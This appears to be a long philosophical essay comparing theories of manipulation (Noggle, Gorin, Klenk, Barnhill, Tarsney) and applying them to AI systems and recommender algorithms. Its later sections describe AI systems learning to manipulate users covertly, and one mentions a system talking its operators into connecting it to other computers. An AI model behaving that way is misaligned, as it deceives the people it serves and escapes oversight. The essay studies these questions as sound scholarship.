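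Such a list covers the familiar cases much better than an account based on trickery or pressure alone, but it doesn't explain why people use one word for both. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation has "a foot in both" coercion and deception. Many manipulators combine the two, for example by exaggerating how much a person's friends will disapprove of her. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that either can occur without the other. Teenagers can pressure a friend to smoke without misleading him, and someone can misdirect a person without pressuring her.

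### Yielding as a mistake

In his more recent theory, the Mistake Account, Noggle tries to find what trickery and pressure have in common. The theory relies on the idea of akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgment about what would be best. Someone who thinks she should go home but stays for another drink is acting akratically. According to the theory, pressure is manipulative when it works by getting the target to choose in this way. Trickery and manipulative pressure therefore both work by causing a mistake, which is a faulty state of mind in the case of trickery and a faulty choice in the case of pressure.

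Cohen sets out the reasoning behind this, drawing on a 2020 article by Noggle. One person can get another to do X by making X so attractive, or the consequences of refusing so bad, that doing X becomes the rational choice. The person who gives in then makes no mistake. Manipulative pressure is an incentive too small to justify doing X, and it works only because the target reacts to it out of proportion. Suppose a teenager nags a parent for a phone. The parent judges that putting up with another week of nagging would be better than buying the phone, but buys it anyway because the nagging is unpleasant now. On this theory, the teenager has manipulated the parent. A parent who calmly decides that a week of peace is worth buying the phone has made no mistake, so the theory gives no reason to say that the nagging manipulated that parent.

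The idea has roots in the 1996 paper, which treated temptation as manipulation because it makes a person's strongest desire conflict with her judgment. But the paper explained sulking differently. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks so that sympathy will make her give his preference more weight than it deserves. Gretel's mistake is about how much his preference matters, and she may act in line with her distorted judgment. The Mistake Account can use either explanation, so it does not require that everyone who gives in to a sulking friend act against their own judgment.

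Cohen's main objection is that people can yield to manipulative pressure without making a mistake. He borrows an example from Barnhill in which one partner wants a family camping trip and the other doesn't. While they are discussing it, the first partner asks the children who wants to go, and the children cheer. The reluctant partner correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. This looks like manipulation, yet the reluctant partner understands what has happened and chooses wisely.

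In another of Cohen's examples, a person is wavering between two options, although one is clearly better for her by her own standards. A friend who cares about her prods and rushes her until she is anxious and irritated enough to shout that she will take the better one. She gives in under pressure, but she chooses correctly. Cohen also doubts, more generally, that every disproportionate response is a mistake, because living with other people requires some readiness to be swayed by them, including when they see something they can't explain at the moment.

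The friend's case is easier for Noggle than the camping trip. The friend succeeds by making the waverer anxious, arguably more anxious than an easy decision warrants. If so, the friend has used a faulty emotion to bring about a good choice. Noggle allowed for this in a 1996 footnote, which describes manipulation that puts someone into a bad state in order to move her to a better one. In the camping trip, Noggle could say that the partner changed the other's circumstances without interfering with their mind, which would make it situational manipulation and outside the theory's main subject. But Irving also changes Tonya's circumstances when he threatens to sulk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this seems to interfere with her psychology at least as directly as Iago's use of the handkerchief interferes with Othello's. Excluding the camping trip on these grounds might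 therefore exclude much of the pressure that the theory was supposed to explain.

In the same entry, Noggle writes that it "remains to be seen" whether his claim about akrasia will convince people, and he refers readers to Cohen's criticism. Noggle and Cohen continue the argument in the Journal of Practical Ethics, commenting on each other's theories.

Even if the claim about akrasia succeeds, the word "mistake" may only hide the differences between the cases. A false belief, an irrelevant worry and a weak-willed choice each fall short of a different standard. *Interpersonal Manipulation* makes this objection to the trickery account, arguing that it gives no unified account of the norms that manipulation undermines. A theory can still be useful without a single standard. Calling something a mistake at least helps a critic know what to look for, which a bare list of deception and pressure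 does not.

### An effect in the mind without a harm

Noggle's theories consider how an influence affects the target's state of mind or, in the case of akrasia, her choice. They do not require any harm to her interests. The friend who rushes the waverer may leave her better off, and Jack would still be manipulating Jill if she had a wonderful holiday with his family. Cohen says that Noggle defines manipulation by the outcome of an influence, while most accounts based on bypassing or subverting reason define it by the process. That description is fair as long as "outcome" means what happens to the target's states of mind.

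Cohen thinks the target's states of mind are not enough to identify manipulation. In one of his examples, a person deserves to feel guilty, and his neighbour makes him feel it by manipulatively rubbing it in. Noggle has a fairly good answer, because people who rub it in usually want more guilt than the offence calls for. A better counterexample is Daphne, who wants Gabby to choose option D over option A. Gabby has no preference between them. Daphne gives her good arguments for B, then for C once Gabby has grown used to B, and finally for D. Gabby reasons well at every step and never learns of the plan. Cohen thinks Daphne has manipulated her. One could reasonably deny it, since Daphne offered only real arguments, but anyone who agrees with Cohen must explain the manipulation by something other than the quality of Gabby's states of mind.

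The 1996 definition also depends less on outcomes than Cohen's label suggests, because it requires only an attempt. The 2020 article, in the passage Cohen quotes, likewise describes trickery and manipulative pressure as attempts to get the target to make a mistake. But according to the published summary of Noggle's book *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status* (2025), an influence is manipulative if it works "by introducing a mistake" into what goes on in the target's mind. On that wording, if Othello had laughed off Iago's hints, Iago would only have tried to manipulate him.

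Taken literally, the newer wording requires an actual effect on the target's mind, whereas the older one required only that the influencer intend such an effect. The newer wording would therefore be harder to apply to a remark without knowing who heard it. But the change may only be in which idea comes first. In 1996 Noggle deliberately started from acting manipulatively and treated being manipulated as secondary, and someone who starts from successful manipulation can still condemn the attempt. A one-sentence summary may also leave out conditions in the full theory.

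*Alignment of Language Agents*, a 2021 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, was an early attempt to apply these ideas to AI systems. Under its definition, a system manipulates a person if it bypasses their deliberation, gets them to adopt a faulty mental state or puts them under pressure, provided that their response benefits the system.

Because this definition does not require intent, it can't rely on the influencer's standard as Noggle did in 1996. A chatbot that repeats an error from its training data has no clear equivalent of the sincerity that clears the zealot of manipulation. The benefit condition partly replaces Noggle's appeal to intention, since it excludes errors that don't benefit the system. But it would also exclude the friend who rushes the waverer purely for her sake, unless achieving one's aim counts as a benefit. If it does, applying the definition to an AI system requires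 some view of what the system is aiming at.

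## Manipulation as the influencer's aim or carelessness

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that one person can manipulate another while giving her only good reasons. He rejects what he calls the Bypass or Subvert View, which holds that manipulation necessarily bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. These are her abilities to revise her beliefs logically, to judge her options by what she believes and values, to adjust those beliefs and values to new information, and to act on her judgment. If Gorin is right, a definition based only on faults in the target's thinking will leave out some cases of manipulation, and it may need to include something about the influencer.

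### Gorin's argument from cases

On the strictest reading of the view, a manipulator does not engage these capacities at all. The usual examples come from the free-will literature. In one, by Alfred Mele, a dean has psychologists brainwash an academic called Beth into working harder. Gorin challenges this reading with the example of Jones, an election candidate who very much doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture in his speeches to attract religious conservatives. His plan depends on their ability to think, since they have to infer that he is like them and treat this as a reason to vote for him. Jones has therefore plausibly manipulated them without bypassing their capacities.

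A defender can reply that Jones subverted the voters' capacities instead. Gorin first takes subversion to mean active interference, where the manipulator causes a state of mind that stops the target's capacities from working properly. Officials do this when they frighten the public before proposing a bill that will tighten their grip on power. Dr Rasmussin does not interfere in this way. His patient, Ms Jackson, is ninety, probably has no more than six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for an ailment that does not threaten her life. He does not intend to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying that it would be futile. He tells her truthfully that 10 per cent of patients do not survive the treatment, when he could have said that 90 per cent do, and she decides that it is too risky. He has exploited the framing effect, a weakness she already had, without causing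 panic or compulsion.

Gorin's third reading covers this case because its test is whether the influence kept the person's capacities from helping her achieve her own ends, whoever is responsible for the weakness. Ms Jackson wants anything that might improve her health or extend her life, and the doctor's phrasing led her to refuse it. But a doctor might serve a severely depressed patient's ends by using the same framing effect to help her make a choice that fits her own considered judgments and that her depression makes difficult.

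Gorin also offers a counterexample to the third reading. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit money when Jacques dies, gives him the strongest arguments for atheism he can find, intending to lead him to suicide. Jacques reflects on the arguments, accepts them, and takes his own life. He deliberated calmly and acted consistently with his own beliefs and values, so James did not keep Jacques's capacities from serving Jacques's ends as he saw them.

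On the fourth, more demanding reading, the function of these capacities is to lead a person to do what she really has reason to do, whatever she currently believes or wants. Jacques may have been wrong to think that atheism would justify suicide, in which case James subverted Jacques's capacities by exploiting that mistake. Gorin replies, as he does to Mills, that a manipulator can also use good reasons to influence his target.

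Gorin gives two examples. In "Trust Me", the speaker plans to tell someone an outrageous lie. To win her trust, he first spends two months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments and criticising other people for lying. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. In "Global Warming", a presidential candidate called Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions, but she cannot win on that platform. She asks polling experts which issues matter most to voters, adopts the popular position on everything else, and argues for it persuasively. Once in office, she aggressively pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin also assumes that the popular policies were objectively correct. He thinks the speaker and Green have manipulated the listener and the voters, even though they all respond to good reasons.

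### False beliefs about the speaker

The people in these two cases still make mistakes, though not in their reasoning. The listener in "Trust Me" thinks she is dealing with an honest adviser. Green's voters do not know what she wants the presidency for, which is highly relevant to whether they should elect her. The speaker and the candidate each knowingly encouraged these mistakes. A theory like Noggle's, which defines manipulation by faulty states of mind, can therefore explain both cases.

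Gorin's earlier examples also fit this explanation, since Jones's voters think he shares their faith and Ms Jackson thinks the decision about the treatment is hers. So his cases count more against the claim that manipulation makes people reason badly than against the claim that it gives them false premises.

Gorin anticipates part of this when he points out that the lie in "Trust Me" never comes, so the listener turns out to have had no reason to withhold her trust. But her trust could be safe and still rest on a false belief about why the speaker was so helpful. In another paper, Gorin defends a "transparency norm" that forbids people to hide intentions relevant to the intentions or interests of the person they are dealing with. The speaker and Green both violate that norm, which may be why their conduct seems manipulative.

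In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk resists explaining manipulation as an attempt to make the target err. In his example, a politician discovers that voters care about the environment. She wins the election by giving them good arguments for protecting it, although she does not care about it herself. Someone might say the voters' mistake is that they act on insincere influence, which people should not do. Klenk objects that this is nearly circular, because manipulation would then be the attempt to make someone violate a norm against being manipulated. His objection seems right about that norm. But the voters may also falsely believe that the politician cares about the environment, and one can call that belief faulty without first identifying any manipulation.

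Suppose the voters had no false belief because the politician said openly that she chose the issue for its popularity, that she had no personal interest in it, and that her arguments were still good. Voters who then supported her would have little to complain about, and it would be odd to say that she had manipulated them. This suggests that the concealment mattered in the original case.

The explanation risks counting too much as manipulation, however, because nearly everyone hides something about their motives. A shop assistant who appears to care whether a coat suits a customer may care only about the commission. To avoid this problem, a defender of the mistake theory has to say which false beliefs about a speaker are relevant to a decision. In "Trust Me", the planned lie is clearly relevant to whether the listener should trust the speaker in general, but much less relevant to whether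 she should accept a sound argument that she can check herself. Gorin thinks that even her good choices during the two months are partly products of manipulation, but that is hard to believe of a choice she would have made if anyone else had given her the same argument.

The case of Jacques is harder to judge because what James does is so terrible. If James only wanted a golf partner for Sunday mornings, and losing his faith would lead Jacques only to stop going to church, James could use the same arguments in the same words. His motive would be selfish, but few people would call him a manipulator. The original case may therefore seem manipulative partly because James is trying to bring about a death, which is a grave wrong whether or not it is manipulation. The versions also differ in that the original James exploits what may be a mistake about what follows from atheism. If the original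 case is not manipulation, the only example left against the third reading is that of the depressed patient, which is also disputable. Gorin expects some readers to say that her doctor does nothing wrong and so does not manipulate her. He agrees that the doctor does nothing wrong, but replies that manipulation is not always even a pro tanto wrong.

### Aims, recklessness and indifference

Even if a mistake theory can explain Gorin's cases, the facts that matter in them are largely about the influencer. Klenk's *Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2021) gives a more general argument for defining manipulation by such facts. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by appealing to the buyer's pride, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, as some philosophers hold, he did not manipulate her, simply because she noticed, even though he behaved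 exactly as he would have if she hadn't. Klenk adds that this view encourages governments to train the public to spot manipulation when they ought to regulate the people who engage in it.

The argument applies to any definition that requires a particular response from the target. But such definitions may be about what it is to be manipulated, which Klenk accepts needs a separate theory. It would not be strange to say that the salesman acted manipulatively but the buyer was too sharp to be manipulated.

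Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation by the influencer's aim, but it requires an attempt to make the target's states of mind worse by the influencer's own standards. Marcia Baron requires less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that it can be enough for someone to aim to get another person to do what he wants while being reckless about how he does it. He need not think of himself as manipulating anyone. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) quotes an earlier paper in which Baron connects manipulativeness with arrogance, including a person's "supposition that others' decisions are for her to make".

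Kate Manne argues that someone can manipulate people without consciously intending to. Her character Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents make them feel guilty, and this is plausibly why she gives them, although she doesn't consciously plan it. One could reply that Joan has an unconscious intention. That would preserve the requirement that manipulation be intentional, but it would also mean that people can't always tell whether they are manipulating someone by asking themselves what they intend.

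Gorin proposes that manipulation is influence that does not track reasons. As Klenk describes it, a person manipulates when he influences someone without caring whether the resulting change is reasonable for her. Klenk thinks this demands too much concern for other people. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine need not care about the lives of everyone who walks past it.

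Klenk instead defines manipulation by indifference to what the influence reveals. In his formulation from 2021, M acts manipulatively towards S if two conditions hold:

1. M aims for S to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second condition is about the method. A parent may be sure a child has excellent reasons to go to bed and still use a bribe or a scare story because it is quicker. Klenk counts this as manipulation, although he suspects it is often permissible. He also allows that influence other than argument can be non-manipulative, since a picture or a display of emotion can help someone recognise a reason.

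This definition handles several cases that were problems for other theories. A teenager who nags for a phone counts as manipulative because the teenager wants the nagging to work and does not care whether it shows the parent any reason to buy one. So does Green, because she argues for popular policies to win and would have argued for others if they had polled better. Her arguments do reveal reasons, but that is not ultimately why she chose them.

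The main worry is that the definition is too broad. Klenk acknowledges that it would make many economic transactions manipulative, because sellers rarely aim to reveal reasons to buyers, but he replies that manipulation need not be wrong. Even his marketer may count as manipulative. If she would have replaced the list of benefits with a picture of a happy family had the picture sold more medicine, she was indifferent in the relevant sense.

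The interview suit raises a similar problem, since most applicants wear one because it helps them get the job. Klenk could say that a suit reveals a reason to hire someone, for instance that the applicant takes the interview seriously, but then he needs a fuller account of what counts as revealing a reason. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), he agrees that the notion needs more work.

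*Interpersonal Manipulation* contains a stricter version of the account, in which influence is manipulative if it fails either of two tests. The influencer must be someone who would have chosen another method if this one had not revealed reasons, and the method must in fact reveal reasons to the target. If the second test is taken literally, a well-meaning teacher would be a manipulator if her explanation was too muddled for anyone to follow. Klenk's 2024 version avoids this result because it requires only that the aim of revealing reasons explains the choice of method. The teacher passes because she chose her words in order to explain something.

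### When the influencer's standards are bad

Werner objects that Noggle's 1996 account, which defines manipulation by the influencer's own ideals, gives strange results when those ideals are bad. In his example, a racist school principal speaks to a student in an elaborately condescending voice so that she will feel insecure and fear what he sees as the superiority of his own group. The principal sincerely thinks this fear is ideal for her, so on Noggle's account he is probably not manipulating her, even if he also wants to stop her from thinking clearly.

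Werner's more extreme character, Egon, believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. He lies to people and plays on their emotions, but as long as he does so for his own benefit, he never leads them away from what he considers ideal, so on this account he never manipulates them. Contrary to what most people would expect, the more a person's selfishness distorts his view of what is good for others, the harder it becomes to call him manipulative.

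On Noggle's account, people can also be blameworthy for behaving well. Suppose the principal still thinks that his student ought to remain uneducated, but one day, out of professional habit, he is helpful and encouraging to her. He is then moving her away from what he considers her ideal condition. If he does this knowingly, Noggle's definition seems to imply that he is manipulating her by treating her with respect.

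Noggle later proposed using different standards for different purposes. The influencer's ideals should determine whether a person is guilty of acting manipulatively, while objective standards may be better for deciding public policy, such as whether doctors may use nudges (small changes in how they present a choice). Werner replies that this leaves no systematic link between the two uses of the word and does not make the first standard any easier for observers to apply.

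He thinks Noggle's account gives too little guidance even to an influencer who wants to behave well. She is supposed to go by her own ideals, but they have to be ideals for the other person. A cautious mother, for example, might wonder how frightened her daughter, an experienced climber, should be of a mountain. If the mother asks how frightened she herself would be, the answer will not suit her daughter. If she imagines having her daughter's training and love of risk, she is close to using her daughter's standard instead of her own. The account does not specify how much of her daughter's training and temperament she should imagine having.

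Klenk's version avoids much of this problem. Egon uses whatever works, so he is clearly indifferent. The principal is a harder case, because he may believe that his tone reveals a real reason for the student to be afraid. Klenk's definition refers to reasons that may actually exist, so a critic has some basis for saying that no such reason existed. But if what matters is the principal's aim in choosing that tone, a sincere bigot may still not count as a manipulator. The case also remains difficult for observers to judge, because they hear the principal's tone without hearing his reasons for using it.

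### Systems without clear intentions

Many websites use automated A/B testing, which shows different versions of a page to different visitors and can adopt the more successful one without anyone's approval. The winning page may include a design known as a roach motel, which makes cancelling a service so tiring that customers give up. Klenk uses this case against the view that manipulation requires an intention to trick someone. The website's owner wanted more sales and may never have looked at the page that produced them. AI systems raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that they may learn manipulative behaviour their designers never intended, partly because developers often train them to imitate data from humans.

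One response is to deny that such influence is manipulation. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, and that in many cases of algorithmic curation nobody can identify one. The influence may still be harmful or unacceptable, and Graff proposes a different account of what is troubling about it. His approach keeps the concept of manipulation close to its ordinary use between people. But it awkwardly implies that a roach motel would be manipulative if a designer chose it to trap customers and not if an automated test selected it because it trapped them, though the customers would be equally stuck.

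Another response is to drop the requirement of intention and use "manipulation" in a looser sense, an option that Jessica Pepp and her colleagues explored in a 2022 chapter, "Manipulative Machines". *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University post about that work, uses the example of a man called Daniel to explain why this can't be the whole solution. Someone's behaviour floods Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the person has not manipulated him. A definition without intention has to exclude such cases while still including manipulation by algorithms. Otherwise, the post suggests, people may have to accept that they do not really know what they mean when they call a machine manipulative.

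The 2021 definition by Kenton and colleagues requires the influencer to benefit, which would exclude Daniel's case if the other person gains nothing from it. But if this person happened to own the nearest bar, they would profit from Daniel's evening even though it was still an accident. The definition seems to lack a connection between the benefit and the behaviour that produced it.

Klenk's account can provide that connection by treating indifference as a feature of a selection process. On this reading, a means of influence has a function, which need not be anyone's intention. An A/B test keeps a page because the page raises sales, and a recommender system offers the next video because that tends to keep people watching. If revealing reasons is no part of the function, the influence is manipulative. The bar owner's behaviour was not selected for its effect on Daniel, so it does not count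 as manipulation.

This is a better answer to Daniel's case than removing intention, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose a recommender system shows someone an excellent article about a disease she has, because people with her browsing history tend to read such articles to the end. The article gives her good reasons to see a doctor, but the system selected it to hold her attention. On Klenk's account this is manipulation, just as it would be if the system had shown her a sensational falsehood for the same reason. Green likewise uses good arguments because they win votes.

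Klenk also admits that generative AI systems might all turn out to be manipulative, which would make the word useless for telling legitimate uses of them from illegitimate ones. In 2021 he suggested that machines may face an obstacle in principle to influencing people without manipulating them, since most could not comprehend causality, let alone what it is for something to be a reason. His later, functional reading does not obviously require a machine to comprehend anything. Revealing reasons would arguably be part of the function of a system's answers if developers selected those answers for how well they helped people understand the evidence, but not if developers selected them only for how long they kept users in the conversation.

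*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* characterises manipulation by incentives, intent and covertness, with harm as a fourth dimension along which definitions can vary. It proposes, roughly, that a system is manipulative if it behaves as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change a person. Researchers can identify incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's decision, the things it affects and the quantity it aims to maximise. Suppose a recommender system's choices can make a user's behaviour more predictable, and predictable users are easier to keep engaged. One arrow runs from the system's decision to the user's behaviour and another from that behaviour to engagement, so changing the user is a way for the system to do better. The paper notes that such incentives depend on how much power a system has over people,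 and that a system that can easily influence them will often have an incentive to change them.

A system may have an incentive without acting on it, so the proposal also mentions intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a test under which a system has intent if one can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. The system does not have to think as humans do. This test would distinguish systematic influence from a chance effect like the one on Daniel.

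The requirement of covertness is more doubtful. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who had not planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how and why advertisers are targeting her and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk thinks the marketing manipulates her although nothing about it is hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good indicator of manipulation on average but warns that relying on it can backfire. The newer *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* includes in its definition the requirements that the system steer a user covertly and towards an objective hidden from the user. Zaire's advertisers would meet neither condition, since she knows that they are targeting her and that they want to sell her baby products.

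### Identical texts with different histories

On most of these accounts, the same words can be manipulative in one case and not in another. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or a friendly conversation. One speaker might say it to remind a forgetful friend of a real obligation, and another because they have found that the friend gives in when she feels guilty. Noggle would distinguish the two cases by how much guilt each speaker thought was appropriate, and Klenk by why each speaker chose those words.

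The same is true of messages that no individual person writes. Klenk discusses the notifications sent by Headspace, a meditation app, and asks why its designers use them. If they chose the notifications to show users that they have reasons to meditate, the notifications are not manipulative. If the designers wanted to increase engagement and would have sent the notifications whether or not they revealed any reasons, the notifications are manipulative, even though they would look the same to a user.

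Finding the difference requires evidence about where a text came from. For a person, that might be a diary, like the one in which the listener in "Trust Me" could eventually discover the plot. For a company or an AI system, it might be a record of what a test measured or what developers rewarded in training. Klenk suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons to that particular user, and treating a discrepancy as a sign of indifference. But a discrepancy could also come from incompetence, as with the muddled teacher. And if the two outputs matched, the system might still have chosen good reasons only because they worked, as Green did.

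## Manipulation as a distorted choice

Customers stuck in a roach motel, a service that is easy to join but hard to leave, have a complaint whether or not anyone meant to trap them, because they are still paying for a service they want to leave. Effect-based accounts start from complaints like this, and a critic who relies on such an account may not need to know what the influencer was thinking.

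At least three kinds of effect might make an influence manipulative: it might harm the target's interests, get her to act against her will, or lead her away from what she would endorse on reflection. Suppose Martin plans to lend his savings to his sister's restaurant, which he wrongly thinks is doing well. A friend who wants him to keep the money frightens him out of making the loan. Martin is better off financially. But if he would have made the loan even knowing that the restaurant was failing, because helping his sister matters more to him than the money, the friend has led him away from both what he wanted and what he would have endorsed. If he would have decided against the loan on learning the truth, the friend has still overridden his will, but has led him to the choice he would endorse on reflection.

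### Combining an effect with a means

Barnhill's definition of manipulation includes an effect on interests, although she begins with Noggle's 1996 account. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, she argues that his account covers too much. In one of her fictional cases, an adviser tells a president that policies that look tough will get him re-elected, and for that reason the president approves torture and invades a country. The president is much too selfish and feels too little guilt, and the adviser may well think so too, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has only given him information and advice. She does call another case manipulation. Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father, who thinks she should save the money, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels.

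The president feels too little guilt and Janice feels too much. Both depart from the ideal, so something else has to explain the difference between the cases. One suggestion is that Janice ends up acting against her interests and the president doesn't. Barnhill rejects this because people can be manipulated for their own good. In her example, a stubborn patient won't take his heart medicine until a nurse asks him flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill counts this as manipulation even though the medicine is good for him.

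Barnhill also considers exempting any influence that simply makes a person more self-interested. But the adviser could motivate the president by stirring up his hatred of graduates of a rival university. She thinks this would seem manipulative if the president could not control that hatred, even if winning the election would be good for him.

She solves this by considering what usually follows from a failing of that kind. In the 2014 version of her definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, manipulation makes a person fall short of ideals in ways that are "typically not in her self-interest" or that will probably work against her on this occasion. The nurse can therefore manipulate the patient even though the patient benefits, because letting flirtation decide such things is not usually good for people. The clause about the particular occasion covers an adviser who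 secretly works for the president's opponent. He stirs up a cool, controlled rivalry that would normally help the president, knowing that this time it will put voters off.

The word "typically" is a problem because the same event fits many descriptions, and the definition does not specify which one to use. Letting someone flirt you into a decision probably turns out badly on the whole, though letting a nurse flirt you into taking prescribed medicine probably turns out well. The definition may also fail to count someone as a manipulator if they corrupt another person in a way that benefits that person. Someone might work on a man's greed until he cheats his sister out of an inheritance. Such greed might typically benefit the person who acts on it, but the man could still reasonably complain later that he had been manipulated.

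Robert Goodin's 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics* refers to the target's will instead. Goodin's test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, is whether the interference is deceptive and whether it is "contrary to the putative will of those subject to it". The putative will is presumably what one can suppose people want, whether or not they have said so. The second part of the test matters for a surprise party, where friends deceive the guest about her evening but can suppose she would be happy with the arrangement. *Summer Reading*, a City Ethics post about the book, explains the definition as a concern with secrecy and ways of undermining resistance.

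Barnhill objects to the first part of the test because Janice may know exactly what her father is doing. The second part is also a problem because a successful manipulator often changes what the target wants. By the time Othello kills Desdemona, he wants to kill her. The test must therefore use either the will he had before Iago started or the will he would have had if he had known the truth. His earlier will is a poor standard because honest persuasion also changes what people want. Whitfield's definition requires deniable methods, but it has a similar clause about getting someone to act other than what the influencer takes their will to be, and an honest friend could do that with a good argument. What Othello would have wanted if he had known the truth is a better standard, but it is not his actual will.

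Cohen gives effects a smaller role. He treats unwanted effects on the target as one of several features that bring an influence closer to a clear case of manipulation, and he does not think any set of these features can strictly define it.

### The choice a person would endorse

Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) bases its definition of manipulation entirely on what the target would endorse. Tarsney wants a stricter standard for AI systems than people apply to each other, and is not trying to capture the ordinary meaning of "manipulation". He is willing to count behaviour that nobody would ordinarily call deceptive or manipulative in a human.

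Tarsney points out that people tolerate much mild deception. A lawyer says she is confident that the jury will find her client innocent, and a car manufacturer advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. People expect this and adjust for it, and they are similar enough in ability that nobody gains too much from it. Tarsney doubts that these protections will work against systems that can write individual messages to millions of people, or against systems that people trust without thinking. He says he follows navigation apps so blindly that they could easily send him past particular restaurants or billboards.

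Tarsney's definition does not mention intent, partly because philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions, and even if they do, it would be hard to establish what a particular system intended. There also may not be a person whose intentions could stand in for the system's, since a political campaign might send voters misleading messages written by a model without anyone on its staff knowing what they said. But his main reason is the practical one that a system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He accepts that intent might still help predict danger, since a system that means to deceive may do so in a wider range of circumstances.

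Tarsney also wants a subjective standard. An objective standard might count a statement as manipulative if it leads people to do things that are harmful or morally bad. He objects that a system could meet this standard while being paternalistic, for example by exaggerating the short-term health benefits of exercise to people who care too little about their future, or by concealing evidence about vaccine side effects so that people hold the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Someone would have to make controversial judgments about rationality and the good to decide which of these interventions were benign. He thinks that in practice, AI systems would promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators.

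He therefore compares people's beliefs and choices with those they would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. In these conditions, a person has seen all the publicly available information relevant to a question or choice, and has had enough time to think about it, given its difficulty. Philosophers often imagine much more ideal conditions, and Tarsney lists four differences:

1. The person has only the information that is available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet, and may lack other relevant facts.
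2. She has seen the records but may not know what they show, because she may draw the wrong conclusion from them.
3. She may deliberate badly or irrationally.
4. Her time and other resources for deliberation are limited.

Tarsney sets these limits deliberately. Nobody can observe what a perfectly rational and fully informed person would do, so a standard based on such a person would bring back the disputes about rationality and values that Tarsney wants to avoid. But it should be possible to put real people in something close to semi-ideal conditions and see what they conclude.

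Tarsney gives parallel definitions of deception and manipulation, in which a "statement" is any linguistic output, however long:

- A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to take the addressee's beliefs on that question further from the ones she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions.
- It is manipulative in relation to a choice if it tends to take what she does further from what she would endorse doing, again judged from semi-ideal conditions.

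The better-informed version of the target endorses a belief or choice if she would consider it appropriate for the target in her actual circumstances. She may endorse something she would not do herself. For instance, she might well advise the target to look something up before choosing, although she would have no reason to look anything up. Tarsney takes the idea from ideal advisor theories in metaethics, which explain what a person ought to do by what an idealised version of her would advise.

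A statement can also be deceptive without being manipulative. A leaflet that hides a vaccine's side effects deceives its readers, but it does not manipulate those who would still choose the vaccine if they knew about the side effects.

Tarsney contrasts this approach with definitions based on process, such as the one in *Alignment of Language Agents*, which counts bypassing a person's deliberation as one form of manipulation if the system benefits. He replies that a system might bypass deliberation by being so trustworthy that people take its advice without thinking, or by using intuitions or rules of thumb to lead them to wise choices. He thinks what matters is whether people end up with beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection.

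This is a good reply to the view that all bypassing is manipulation. It works less well against Hanna and Renzo, who think that manipulation makes deliberation worse, since relying on a trustworthy adviser may be a good way to deliberate. The reply also doesn't establish that a good outcome is enough. One patient might take a drug because her doctor is reliable, and another because her doctor frightened her. Both might endorse the choice on reflection, but the frightened patient still seems to have a complaint that the other lacks.

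### Measuring the distance

Applying Tarsney's definition of deception requires a way to tell whether a belief has moved further from the one a person would endorse. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a new bypass would reduce traffic in her town. With all the public evidence and time to think, she would put it at 0.60. A text that raises her estimate to 0.50 is not deceptive, because it moves her closer to 0.60. A text that lowers it to 0.20 is deceptive. So is a text that raises it to 0.95, because it overshoots 0.60 and leaves her further away than she started.

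For other cases the measure of distance matters. The simplest is the absolute difference between the two probabilities. Tarsney also mentions Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If q is the endorsed probability and p is the reader's actual one, it is:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The natural logarithm gives the divergence in nats. At the start, q is 0.60 and p is 0.30, so the divergence is 0.416 − 0.224, or about 0.19 nats.

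| Reader's probability | Absolute distance from 0.60 | Divergence in nats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (before reading) | 0.30 | 0.19 | starting point |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | not deceptive |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.38 | deceptive |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.56 | deceptive |
| 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.25 | depends on the measure |

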